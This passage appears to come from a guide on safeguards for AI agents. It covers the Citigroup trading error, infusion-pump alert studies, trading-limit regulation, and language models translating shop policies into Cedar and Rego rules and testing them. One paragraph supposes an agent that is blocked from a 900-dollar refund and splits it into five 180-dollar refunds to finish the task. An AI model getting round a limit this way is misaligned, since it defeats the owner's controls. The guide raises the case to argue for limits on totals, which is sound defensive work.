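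The trader wanted to sell a *basket*, a set of shares that trade together, to offset the risk from a client's order. A tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order system. The system had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for its quantity in index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

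The trader then checked a field that multiplied the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system substituted minus 1 for the price and the field displayed minus 58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time. Sixty-five came from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. One soft limit, of 100 million dollars, applied to the basket's total value, which the system called "Wave notional". Its warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, reading only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list.

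The hard limits of 2 billion dollars and 200 million shares per stock removed 58 of the 349 orders. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

| Stage | Orders | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | 444 billion |
| Hard limits block the largest orders | 58 | 248 billion |
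| The trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | 7 billion |
| The rest reach a trading algorithm | 284 | 189 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders after trading begins | 242 | 163 billion |
| Orders remain that no control has suspended | 42 | 24.6 billion |

The FCA said the firm's controls blocked 255 billion dollars of the basket but not the other 189 billion. The algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, so it had sold only 1.4 billion dollars of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost 48 million dollars on the trade, and the two fines came to about 62 million pounds.

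A hard limit on the basket's total value would have blocked the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at 4 billion dollars by 2022, but the firm had never added it to the European version of the system. Limits on single stocks were not enough, because a basket of 349 stocks at just under 2 billion dollars each totals almost 700 billion dollars without breaking a 2-billion-dollar limit on any one stock. Similarly, a 200-dollar limit on each refund allows ten refunds of 190 dollars.

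Another hard limit would have worked, according to the FCA. It blocked any order for more than 95% of a company's normal daily trading volume. Citigroup applied it to orders sent straight to an exchange, but not to those sent through the algorithm.

Within two weeks the firm had added both limits and cut the limit on each stock from 2 billion to 250 million dollars. The new limit on baskets was 4 billion dollars, the same as in New York but still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader types 580 million instead of 58 million, the basket limit will not block the order, and the firm will again depend on a soft warning.

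The regulators criticised the pop-up because traders could override its warnings without reading them. The trader also accepted the second pop-up, which gave one correct total, so a shorter list of warnings might not have been enough. The PRA also describes signs that the warnings had become less effective. In 2020 the firm's auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders in the region overrode soft limits. Later that year a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that turned out to be important, and explained that traders saw it frequently.

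One of the controls that operated during trading had an out-of-date threshold. It suspended sales of a stock whose price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. The threshold had been 5% until March 2020, when the firm raised it because the start of the COVID pandemic had made prices unstable. Nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The control suspended eight orders, and the FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold.

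### Dose limits in hospitals

The Citigroup case is a single incident, but hospitals have recorded how staff respond to millions of infusion pump alerts. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps issued about one alert for every three infusions that used the drug library. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts that warned of a large change from the current rate. All the researchers worked for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, though the figures do not make the product look good.

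*High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) also found that staff overrode most alerts, even for drugs that are especially dangerous in the wrong dose.

Careful staff can still have a high override rate, because nurses often raise a dose step by step until it works, and a pump may give a warning at every step. In the unit that Melton and colleagues studied, one patient accounted for three-quarters of all alerts in one month. But a warning about a real error looks the same as the hundreds that a nurse has correctly dismissed.

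In Souza and colleagues' data, hard limits produced only about one in thirteen alerts but 68% of the "good catches", in which an alert led staff to change the infusion. That share is high partly because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch. They also had no information on how many of the original doses would have hurt anyone.

Melton and colleagues found that over three years, hard maximum limits on infusion pumps stopped 160 attempts to give newborns too high a dose, in one case 29 times the maximum. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been running the pump fast on purpose to fill the tubing. Soft maximum limits were also useful. They gave 10,168 alerts, and although staff overrode 79% of them, they cancelled or changed the infusion in the other 2,093 cases.

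*Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit* reports that the pumps intercepted 92 programming errors, about 97% of them above a hard limit. Reviewers judged that 49% of the errors could have had moderate, serious or catastrophic consequences. *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo, 2010) compared types of pump on a simulated ward. Its results indicate that smart pumps may reduce errors if all the limits are hard or if staff also scan bar codes.

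These studies mostly count errors that set off an alert. Kuitunen and colleagues instead tested which errors would fail to set one off. They programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, first with correct doses and then with mistakes based on the unit's error reports.

| What the researchers programmed | Cases | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 32 | 0 |
| Ten times the dose | 32 | 32 |
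| Five times the dose | 32 | 26 |
| Twice the dose | 32 | 12 |
| The rate meant for a different drug | 98 | 24 |

The limits, set by a simple formula, caught every tenfold error and gave no false alarms. They missed most of the doubled doses and about three-quarters of the mix-ups between drugs, because those values were within the usual range. Lowering the limits would catch more of these errors but would also produce alerts for babies who need high doses. A pump that received the prescription electronically could detect any doubled dose by comparing the programmed dose with the one the doctor ordered.

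Errors within the allowed range seem to be common on hospital wards. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a study of English hospitals, cites an earlier survey that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. The survey team estimated that smart pumps on their own would have prevented only one of these errors.

The English study reached a similar result. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018) had observers check 2,008 infusions in 16 hospital trusts. They found errors in 10.3% of infusions with a smart pump and 10.8% of those with other pumps, a difference well within chance. The drug library had no suitable entry for a third of the smart-pump infusions. One of the most frequent errors across all the infusions was giving a drug or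 fluid that nobody had ordered, which a dose limit cannot detect because the dose may be normal.

Lyons and colleagues' observers saw only infusions already running, so they could not count errors that a pump had stopped beforehand. They also watched each ward too briefly to expect many rare, severe errors. Their result is therefore compatible with the 160 intercepted overdoses that Melton and colleagues reported. Together, the studies suggest that dose limits stop a small number of very large errors and have little effect on the many smaller ones.

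Staff can also avoid the limits altogether. In the unit that Melton and colleagues studied, 13% of infusions started in a basic mode that bypasses the drug library, partly because the library listed too few of the fluids that nurses were using. Even hard limits could be avoided on the pumps that Souza and colleagues studied, because a nurse who reached one could stop using the safety software instead of lowering the dose.

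### Applying these cases to AI agents

These traders and nurses were human, but some of the lessons are about arithmetic and apply to any user, including an AI agent. A limit on each item in a basket does not limit the basket's total, and an upper limit on doses does not block a doubled dose that is still within the usual range.

The rates are much less likely to apply to AI agents. Nurses' 92.9% override rate reflects busy wards and particular drug libraries, and a shop supervisor who gets ten warnings a day might read every one. But people let most of the dangerous coding commands through in Anthropic's test, which gives no reason to expect supervisors of agents to do much better than nurses.

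Agents may also make different mistakes from people. Typical human typing errors include a misplaced decimal point or a number in the wrong field, and limits are good at catching the huge values that result. A language model may instead misread a conversation and refund a plausible amount on the wrong order. If most agent errors are of this second kind, upper limits will prevent a smaller share of them than the tenfold results suggest. The hospital studies recorded only what people did, so they don't show how often agents make such errors.

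An agent can read 711 warnings in seconds, which the Citigroup trader could not, but it can also try again faster. After the validation layer blocks a 900-dollar refund, the agent might propose five refunds of 180 dollars, either because it has misunderstood the limit or because it is trying to finish the task. If the shop runs many copies of the same agent, they may all make the same mistake at once. Limits on totals are therefore more important for agents than for clerks. There may also be less time to notice a mistake. The trader had fourteen minutes while an algorithm sold the shares gradually, but a refund may leave the shop's account immediately.

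### Who chooses the number

Financial regulators require firms to limit orders before they reach the market, but let each firm set the numbers. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters", but gives no figure. The EU standard RTS 6, whose chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* also forms part of British law, requires limits that stop orders of an "uncommonly large" value or size.

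A limit on "uncommonly large" orders depends on what is usual, so it shares the weakness of other limits based on past orders. But RTS 6 also requires firms to base their market and credit risk limits on their capital, trading strategy and tolerance for risk, among other things. These limits therefore reflect how much the firm can afford to lose, which cannot be worked out from past orders.

A regulator would struggle to choose one figure for everyone, because a limit high enough for a large bank's ordinary business could let a small broker bankrupt itself with a single order. The best limit in the cost example would also differ from shop to shop, because it depends on how much a delay costs each shop.

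The drawback is that firms can choose badly. Citigroup had set its own limits before the 2022 incident, and the PRA had repeatedly criticised its trading controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which summarises inspections by the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business, firms that could not show why they had chosen their limits, and firms that let an exchange set the limits for them. A shop that copied the 1,000-dollar refund limit from AWS's tutorial would, in effect, also be letting someone else set its limit.

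Regulators specify many of the limits a firm must have, but not their numerical values. Rule 15c3-5 covers both single orders and orders over a short period, and it requires a limit on each customer's total exposure. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it, so that a burst of orders cannot exceed a limit before the total is updated. It also requires a cap on how many times a trading program can repeat the same strategy. When the program reaches the cap, it must shut down until a designated member of staff restarts it.

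A 2021 incident at Citigroup shows why such controls are useful. A software bug had switched off the bank's check for duplicate orders, and the system turned one client's order into more than a million, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it. An agent that keeps repeating a refund call because the payment service is slow could do similar damage on a smaller scale. The shop could use the same kind of control, for example by suspending the agent after five refund calls in a minute.

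RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its own limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. In the Citigroup case, by contrast, the trader who made the mistake could also dismiss the pop-up warning.

People can also get around a limit by changing it. According to the PRA, Citigroup's traders changed one limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required, and did not realise that they needed it. Thirty-one of the changes raised the limit.

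FINRA found that some firms had no adequate way to ensure that temporary limit increases ended. It recommends a process for approving and recording each increase and for restoring the original limit. Rule 15c3-5 requires a review of all such controls at least once a year, but a shop that raises its refund limit for December can act sooner by giving the increase an end date, so that the validation layer automatically restores the 200-dollar limit in January.

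## Turning a written policy into executable rules

A refund limit covers only one clause of the shop's written policy. Someone has to turn the other clauses into rules too, and those rules can run without errors but still differ in meaning from the policy. Developers increasingly use language models to write the rules, so researchers have begun to measure how often the models get them wrong.

### Translating one paragraph

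Suppose the shop's manager writes this policy:

> Service agents may refund orders that the customer has paid for, up to 200 dollars. The customer must first send the goods back, unless they arrived broken. All other refunds need a manager's approval.

The translator breaks it into parts and finds something in the program to stand for each one.

| Part | Words in the policy | In the rule | Question left open |
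|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Service agents" | `service_agent` | Does this include the AI agent, or only human staff? |
| Action | "may refund" | `issue_refund` | Is store credit a refund? |
| Object | "orders that the customer has paid for" | `order.paid` | Does a deposit count as payment? |
| Condition | "up to 200 dollars" | `amount <= 200` | Is the limit for each refund or for the whole order? |
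| Condition | "must first send the goods back" | `order.goods_returned` | Is it enough to post the parcel, or must it reach the warehouse? |
| Exception | "unless they arrived broken" | `order.arrived_broken` | Is the customer's word enough? |
| Default | "All other refunds need a manager's approval" | refuse the call and alert a manager | What if no manager is on duty? |

Whoever translates a policy into code has to settle each question the wording leaves open, because a program needs a definite test. For example, the test `amount <= 200` applies a refund limit to each refund, not to the whole order.

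Here is a plausible translation into slightly simplified Cedar, the rule language AgentCore uses. The parentheses hold the actor, the action and the object, and `&&` means "and".

```
permit (service_agent, issue_refund, order)
when { order.paid && amount <= 200 && order.goods_returned };

permit (service_agent, issue_refund, order)
when { order.arrived_broken };
```

Cedar allows a call if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does, and it refuses everything else. Both rules are valid, and each looks like part of the policy. But the second rule's only condition is the damage, so for broken goods it removes the payment requirement and the 200-dollar limit as well. The manager meant to waive only the return of the goods. A correct translation puts the exception beside the condition it waives, with `||` meaning "or":

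```
permit (service_agent, issue_refund, order)
when { order.paid && amount <= 200
       && (order.goods_returned || order.arrived_broken) };
```

| Proposed refund | Two rules | One rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90 dollars, paid, lamp returned | allow | allow |
| 90 dollars, paid, lamp arrived broken | allow | allow |
| 90 dollars, paid, working lamp not returned | block | block |
| 900 dollars, paid, lamp arrived broken | allow | block |
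| 90 dollars, never paid, lamp arrived broken | allow | block |

Someone who tried only the first three refunds would find no difference between the two versions.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe the same mistake in a payments policy. A company lets its finance managers pay invoices only during business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the request comes from the corporate network. If the translator writes the network exception as a separate rule, managers on that network can pay invoices at midnight.

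### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

Software can immediately tell whether a rule is valid Cedar, but to check its meaning, someone has to state separately what the rule should allow. Zhou and colleagues built a collection of policies with such statements attached and kept 375 of them for testing. Each check sets either the most the rules may allow or the least they must allow, and a solver looks for any possible request that breaks one of these bounds.

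The models had one attempt at each policy and no feedback. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the policies but passed every check on only 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and passed every check on 30.7%. The two models passed 71% and 73% of the checks on an average policy, so most of the translations were partly right.

These policies were unusually demanding. The researchers generated them by combining restrictions and overrides, and another model then wrote the English versions, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. A much smaller model reached 46.9% after training on similar examples, perhaps partly because it learned the collection's conventions. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's direct translation matched the reference policy in 66.0% of cases on a different set of 200 policies. The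 shop's paragraph is simpler than most of these policies, and a good model might well translate it correctly.

Researchers had noticed in earlier models that valid output could still be incorrect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. One reviewer screened 71 records from six databases and kept 38. Three of the researchers later screened the results of a repeated search and mostly agreed with one another. But that search returned only 13 of the 38 studies, and it turned up ten others that the original search should have found. The review is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to the field.

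Its main figures on translation come from a test in which models turn descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave valid output 96.1% of the time, but its output had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These results are now mostly of historical interest, and the test did not cover safety rules.

Tests in other formal languages have had mixed results. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) covers TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) covers Rocq, a language for proofs about programs.

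| Model | Task | Valid output | Passed the test of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Planning problems | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 | TLA+ specifications | 100% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Rocq specifications | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cedar policies | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Cedar policies | 100% | 30.7% |

The tasks and tests differ too much for the table to show whether models have improved. In Rocq the main difficulty was still writing valid code, whereas in Cedar nearly all the remaining errors are in what the code means, and a validator will not catch those.

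### Four recurring faults

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, looked at what goes wrong in such translations. They had Claude translate 372 English statements about who may do what into Rego, another widely used rule language. They describe four faults that a syntax check does not detect, shown here with examples from the shop:

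- The model leaves out a ban. "Agents may not refund gift cards" becomes a set of rules that permits nothing by default but forbids nothing either. If another rule permits all refunds under 200 dollars, the agent can refund gift cards.
- The model drops a condition. "Customers may cancel their own orders" becomes permission to cancel anyone's order.
- The model widens the actor. "The assigned clerk may approve the refund" becomes permission for every clerk.
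- The model sets no default. The rules then give no answer in cases they don't cover, and some programs treat the lack of an answer as permission.

With a single prompt, Claude got five of the eight bans wrong. It left out the ownership condition in three of the five policies that needed one, and the status condition (such as "pending") in four of the nine that needed one. These cases show that the faults occur, but there are too few to predict how often a shop would encounter them.

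The researchers then split the task into steps. The system first separates compound sentences. For example, a rule that nurses can read prescriptions but not change them becomes two statements. The system extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each statement and checks them against a list of the organisation's valid terms. Claude writes the Rego code only after these checks. Other software compiles the code, checks its style and returns any errors for correction, up to three times. Finally, the system generates tests and runs them.

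| Measure | Single prompt | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all checks, out of 372 statements | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Passed all checks, out of the 77 statements that both methods translated | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Bans written as active rules | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership condition present | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status condition present | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Most of the rise from 15.3% to 50.3% comes from translating more statements. The single prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 statements, while the stepwise system attempted 206. The second row compares quality more fairly and shows a smaller but still substantial improvement.

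The perfect scores for ownership and status are largely due to two fixed checks. If a statement contains words such as "their own" or "pending" and the rule has no matching condition, the system sends the rule back. These checks are a sensible safeguard against known faults, but they don't cover phrases such as "during business hours", which Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy leave to future work. The system also writes its tests from its own breakdown of the statement, so if that breakdown is wrong, an incorrect rule can still pass.

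### Guard code for an airline

Company policies are longer than single statements, and a translator must also work out which tools each passage governs. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM compiled the airline policy from τ-bench into guard code, short programs that run before each tool call, in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025).

A model links passages of the policy to tools and writes examples of requests that comply with each passage or violate it. A second model turns the examples into tests, writes a guard, and revises the guard until it passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. The guard can use the tool call's parameters, the conversation, and lookups in the airline's records.

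At the first stage, GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that human annotators had linked to the tools, and 88% of the links it made were correct. The researchers consider missing passages the bigger problem, since an expert can easily delete a wrong link but may not notice a missing one. When they lengthened the document with irrelevant retail policies, an accuracy score that penalizes both kinds of error fell from 0.80 to 0.65.

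The researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change records. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of them on average when a person had supplied the links, and 75% when the whole process was automatic. Many failures were on permitted requests, so an agent with such a guard would wrongly refuse some customers. The researchers attribute these failures to faulty code that kept the guard from finishing.

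Even these imperfect guards improved results on a set of 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With the guards, 68.5% of attempts succeeded, up from 45.0%, and all ten attempts succeeded on 11 tasks, up from 5. The models are now old, and the test covered one short policy.

Yu and colleagues translated a later version of the same airline policy and counted the defects in the draft rules. A fixed set of checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for a retail shop. Some drafts depended on a parameter that the tool did not have, and others required confirmation before a simple lookup. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

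Some errors passed all these checks. A telephone company's policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the system produced the opposite rule, which forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. That rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in otherwise successful conversations.

Another rule was too broad. The airline lets customers change cabin on basic economy flights but not change the flights themselves. One tool makes both kinds of change, and the rule blocked both. The researchers' hand-written reference rules had the same fault. In the retail test, the validation layer still allowed 40 violations, and 21 of them broke one of two clauses that the system had not encoded. One clause limits where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.

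### Laws and standards

Laws and official standards are harder to translate than a company's instructions to its staff because they often use general terms and refer to other passages. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar stepwise method to parts of the EU AI Act, a US risk-management framework, the US health-privacy rule (HIPAA), and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI.

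One system divides each document into paragraphs and selects those likely to contain an obligation. A language model then fills in a fixed form for each rule, with fields for the actor, conditions, exceptions, requirement and evidence. A second model checks for faults, and a third makes small repairs. The system also merges duplicates and can use a solver to check for contradictions.

It found rules in 55% of the relevant passages of the EU AI Act and in 71% to 76% of those in the other documents. The contents of the forms matched the human versions much less closely, averaging 0.24 to 0.30 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A language model did much of the scoring, and some mismatches may be harmless differences in wording. Still, the scores don't fit well with the paper's claim that the rules closely match strong human work.

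The share of rules that can be tested also varies by document. The system classified 85.7% of the HIPAA rules as checkable with a pass-or-fail test, but only 33.3% of the rules from the EU AI Act.

Datla and colleagues then used three of the HIPAA rules to check an assistant's answers to 60 prompts, two-thirds of which hid or combined improper requests. The share of answers that broke the rules, as graded by a judge model, fell from 34% to 5%. Rules taken from a legal text can therefore be useful, but the researchers had picked three that were easy to test, and they checked only text, not tool calls.

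The remaining errors resemble those in the shop's paragraph. The system dropped qualifying phrases, mishandled exceptions within exceptions, and missed conditions stated elsewhere in the document. It also confused "may", "should" and "shall", which can turn a permission into a duty.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The manager's paragraph doesn't mention the account that receives the money, so even the correct translation would let the agent send 120 dollars to a stranger.

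Software can find many other faults without any information about what the shop wants. A validator checks each rule against the language's grammar and the list of tools, and a solver checks the rules against one another. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, combine such checks with a judge model that compares the rules with the source text. When a check fails, the model that wrote the rules receives the error and tries again.

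A language model can remove a contradiction in this way, but it may lack the information to choose which rule to keep. If the manager had written both "no refund may exceed 200 dollars" and "we refund broken goods in full", the model could make the rules consistent by keeping either one, but it would be making a decision that belongs to the manager.

When a written policy omits a condition, the rules can't be checked against the text for that condition. Suppose two shops adopt the same policy paragraph, which doesn't say where refunds should go. One shop wants refunds to go only to the account that paid, and the other lets customers choose any account. A translator that receives only the paragraph can't tell the shops apart. If it gives both the same rules, at least one shop ends up with a specification gap.

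Many shops return money to the original account, so a model trained on many refund policies might add that condition even if the policy doesn't state it. This would suit a shop that intended the condition but wrongly block refunds at one that didn't. Palumbo and colleagues write that when a condition is omitted, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent". They recommend checking that every written requirement has at least one rule. This would catch a requirement the translator skipped, but not one the manager left out of the policy.

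Mondl and colleagues used their system to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into executable rules. To match another team's hand-written safeguards, they needed further rules that were "not derivable from the policy text alone". One required the date on a medication order to fall within a set period. They had Claude Opus 4.7 copy the extra rules from the other team's program.

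The finished rules blocked 253 of the 259 recorded runs in which an agent tried to change a record during an ordinary task. The researchers treat this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. But the figure does not show how many of those changes a hospital would want blocked, and an agent that can rarely update records is of little use.

### Asking the author

A model translating a written policy into rules can ask the manager where refunds should go instead of guessing. When two shops have identically worded policies, each manager's answer gives the model information that the wording doesn't.

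AutoCedar, a system built by Vatsa and colleagues, asks a reviewer whether a list of who may do something is complete when the source document doesn't say. It also shows the reviewer each condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from. A model writes the policy only after the reviewer has approved the conditions, and a solver then checks the policy against them.

In one of their examples, a musician writes that band members may download an album. If the translator gives each user a label such as "band member", members of any band can download it. The correct rule checks whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. A reviewer who sees the label early on can catch the mistake, but later checks cannot, because they rely on the labels the translator chose.

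AutoCedar's policy matched the reference in 89.0% of the 200 cases, compared with 66.0% for direct translation by the same model. Another test used 316 access requests from written requirements in healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's rules could represent 270 of them and decided 268 correctly, while direct translation could represent 253 and decided 109 correctly.

This is good evidence that the whole method works but weaker evidence that asking questions helps, because the system also divides the task and repairs its errors with a solver's help. AutoCedar can also use a second language model as the reviewer, which may catch misreadings. But that model checks each piece against the same document, so it has no more information than the first about what the manager left out.

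Dantas and colleagues discuss two other systems, NL2Spec and ClarifySTL, that ask users about unclear requirements. They conclude that such dialogues reduce errors but do not eliminate them, and that no study they reviewed reported an error rate below 10% outside narrow domains.

A model is more likely to ask about a phrase that looks ambiguous, such as "up to 200 dollars", than about a subject the policy leaves out. The shop can find some of these omissions mechanically by comparing the policy with the refund tool's parameters. The tool has a parameter called `account`, but no clause in the policy mentions an account, so a rule may be missing. The list of unsafe refunds from the hazard analysis would reveal the same possible gap. The shop could also have a model translate the finished rules back into prose for the manager to read.

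The manager still has to give a complete answer. "The account that paid" is incomplete, though it sounds complete, because a rule based on it blocks every refund to a customer whose card has since expired. The translator can write that rule in seconds, and the manager may not think of expired cards until one of those customers complains.

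## Testing the rules and revising them

Since translating the manager's paragraph, the shop has added one condition, that refunds go to the account that paid. Its rule now reads:

```
permit (service_agent, issue_refund, order)
when { order.paid && amount <= 200
       && (order.goods_returned || order.arrived_broken)
       && account == order.paying_account };
```

The shop can test this rule before any money depends on it. The quickest checks find requirements that no rule covers. It takes more work to find wrong thresholds or combinations of circumstances that nobody considered.

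### Matching rules to requirements

A coverage check means taking each requirement and looking for the part of the rule that enforces it. The shop's requirements come from the manager and the earlier hazard analysis.

| Requirement | Source | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has paid | Manager's paragraph | `order.paid` |
| The refund is at most 200 dollars | Manager's paragraph | `amount <= 200` |
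| The customer has returned the goods, unless they arrived broken | Manager's paragraph | The returned-or-broken condition |
| The money goes to the account that paid | Manager's later answer | The account condition |
| A manager approves all other refunds | Manager's paragraph | Nothing alerts the manager |
| Refunds on an order do not add up to more than the shop owes | Hazard analysis | Nothing |
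| The bank has not already reversed the payment | Hazard analysis | Nothing |

The last two gaps let the agent return the same money twice. A `permit` rule can't send an alert, so the shop needs another program for the manager's approval.

A faithfulness check works in the other direction, tracing each condition in the rule back to its source. Suppose the language model that drafted the rule had added `order.age_days <= 30` because many shops refuse refunds after a month. Nothing the manager wrote or said supports that condition. The manager might decide to keep it, but if it was unwanted and nobody noticed it, it would block legitimate refunds until customers complained.

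These two checks establish only that each requirement has a matching rule, not that the rule means the same thing as the requirement. The faulty translation with two separate rules would pass both checks, since every clause had a rule and vice versa, even though it allowed a 900-dollar refund for a broken lamp.

### Translating rules back into English

A reviewer can check a rule's meaning by turning it back into a sentence and comparing that with the original. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) automated this comparison in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, using 714 policy sentences from the requirements documents of health-record, course-registration and conference systems. For each sentence, a language model filled in a fixed form with the person, action, resource and condition, and a program turned the forms into rules.

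The check writes each rule as a plain English sentence and uses a language model to judge whether the source sentence states that rule. To test the check, the researchers inserted 650 errors into existing sets of rules.

| Inserted error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Resource too broad, such as a whole patient record instead of an ID number | 120 | 90.8% |
| Wrong resource | 120 | 98.3% |
| Wrong person or role | 120 | 95.0% |
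| Wrong action | 120 | 86.7% |
| Permission and ban swapped | 120 | 100% |
| Wrong automatic response to an event | 50 | 100% |
| All | 650 | 94.6% |

An older set of tests, which checked only whether the rules were well formed, found 9.2% of the errors in the first row.

The check rarely raised false alarms on permissions, flagging 2.3% of 610 correct rules. It also flagged 2 of 23 correct bans and 15 of 58 correct duties. Some of the flagged duties may have been real mistakes in rules the researchers had assumed were right. One of them sent a message to the system when the sentence required sending it to the authors.

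Habib and colleagues also ran the check on their own system's translations, which contained errors in 31 sentences. The check flagged 75 sentences, including 26 of those 31. Of the other 49, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. A reviewer who reread only the flagged sentences, about a tenth of the total, would find most of the errors.

The system found many of these errors without translating the rules back. In 18 of the 31 errors, the model had recorded a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing belongs to another, which left no rule to translate. The system found 17 of these 18, mostly through simple pattern checks that the researchers had added for this fault. It found nine of the other 13.

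In four of the 31 errors, a rule had lost a condition, and the check missed three of those four. It missed two of the other 27. None of the 650 inserted errors removed a condition, so the 94.6% figure is a poor guide to how often the check would detect that "customers may cancel their own orders" had become "customers may cancel orders". The fixed form also has no place for quantities, so it could not record the shop's 200-dollar limit.

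### Boundary cases and altered rules

The shop can test its limit by running the rule on sample refunds and comparing its decisions with the correct ones. The most useful amounts to test are $199.99, $200 and $200.01, which are just below, at and just above the limit. They would expose a rule written as "less than 200" when the policy is "up to 200". Testing $0 and -$90 as well would show whether the author forgot a lower limit.

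Combinations of facts need testing too. If the money goes to the right account, the verdict depends on the amount and three yes-or-no facts: whether the customer paid, whether the goods came back, and whether they arrived broken. With the three amounts around the limit, that makes 24 cases, few enough to run all of them. The faulty two-rule translation gives the wrong verdict on eight. Someone has to decide the right verdict for each case first, preferably without looking at the program's answer.

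The shop can check whether its tests are good enough by deliberately putting an error in the rule and seeing whether any test fails. Programmers call this *mutation testing*. Suppose the shop has only three tests, all for 90-dollar refunds on paid orders. The rule should allow a refund if the customer returned the lamp or if it arrived broken, and block one if the customer kept a working lamp.

| Change to the rule | Does a test fail? | Extra test that would fail |
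|---|---|---|
| "Returned or broken" becomes "returned and broken" | yes | |
| Returned-or-broken condition deleted | yes | |
| Payment condition deleted | no | Unpaid order: block |
| 200 becomes 2,000 | no | 200.01 dollars: block |
| "At most 200" becomes "less than 200" | no | 200 dollars: allow |
| Account condition deleted | no | Stranger's account: block |

Four of the six damaged rules pass all three tests, so the shop should add the four tests in the last column. But this method can only alter conditions that the rule contains. The shop's rule has no condition on earlier refunds, so the method can't show that it needs one.

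An experiment in *ToolGuardian* shows that a weak set of tests can miss the loss of important rules. The researchers took a checker with a perfect score and deleted its rules about combinations of actions. It still judged all 12 single-action scenarios correctly, but it allowed four harmful sequences, such as reading private data and then sending something over the network. If the tests had covered only single actions, both versions would have had perfect scores.

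*ToolGuardian* warns that a deterministic rule can still be incorrect. A fixed rule that passes a test will pass it again until someone changes the rule or the facts it uses, but the result doesn't show whether the rule is correct for untested cases.

### Scenarios written by someone else

People who write both a rule and its tests are likely to overlook the same cases in both. The 20 scenarios in *ToolGuardian* have this weakness because the researchers designed them together with the rules. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score shows only that the program matches its specification, and they recommend adding scenarios written by independent authors.

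The shop could ask a clerk who has never read the rule to describe twenty refunds from memory and say whether each should be allowed. The clerk might remember a customer whose card had expired and who wanted the money sent to a new account. If the clerk would allow that refund but the rule would block it, the manager has to decide which decision is right, since clerks also make mistakes.

It helps to ask people with different jobs for test cases. A fraud investigator would probably think of customers who reverse a payment through their bank and then also ask the shop for a refund. Two clerks who trained with the same handbook may both overlook that case.

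### Searching for a counterexample

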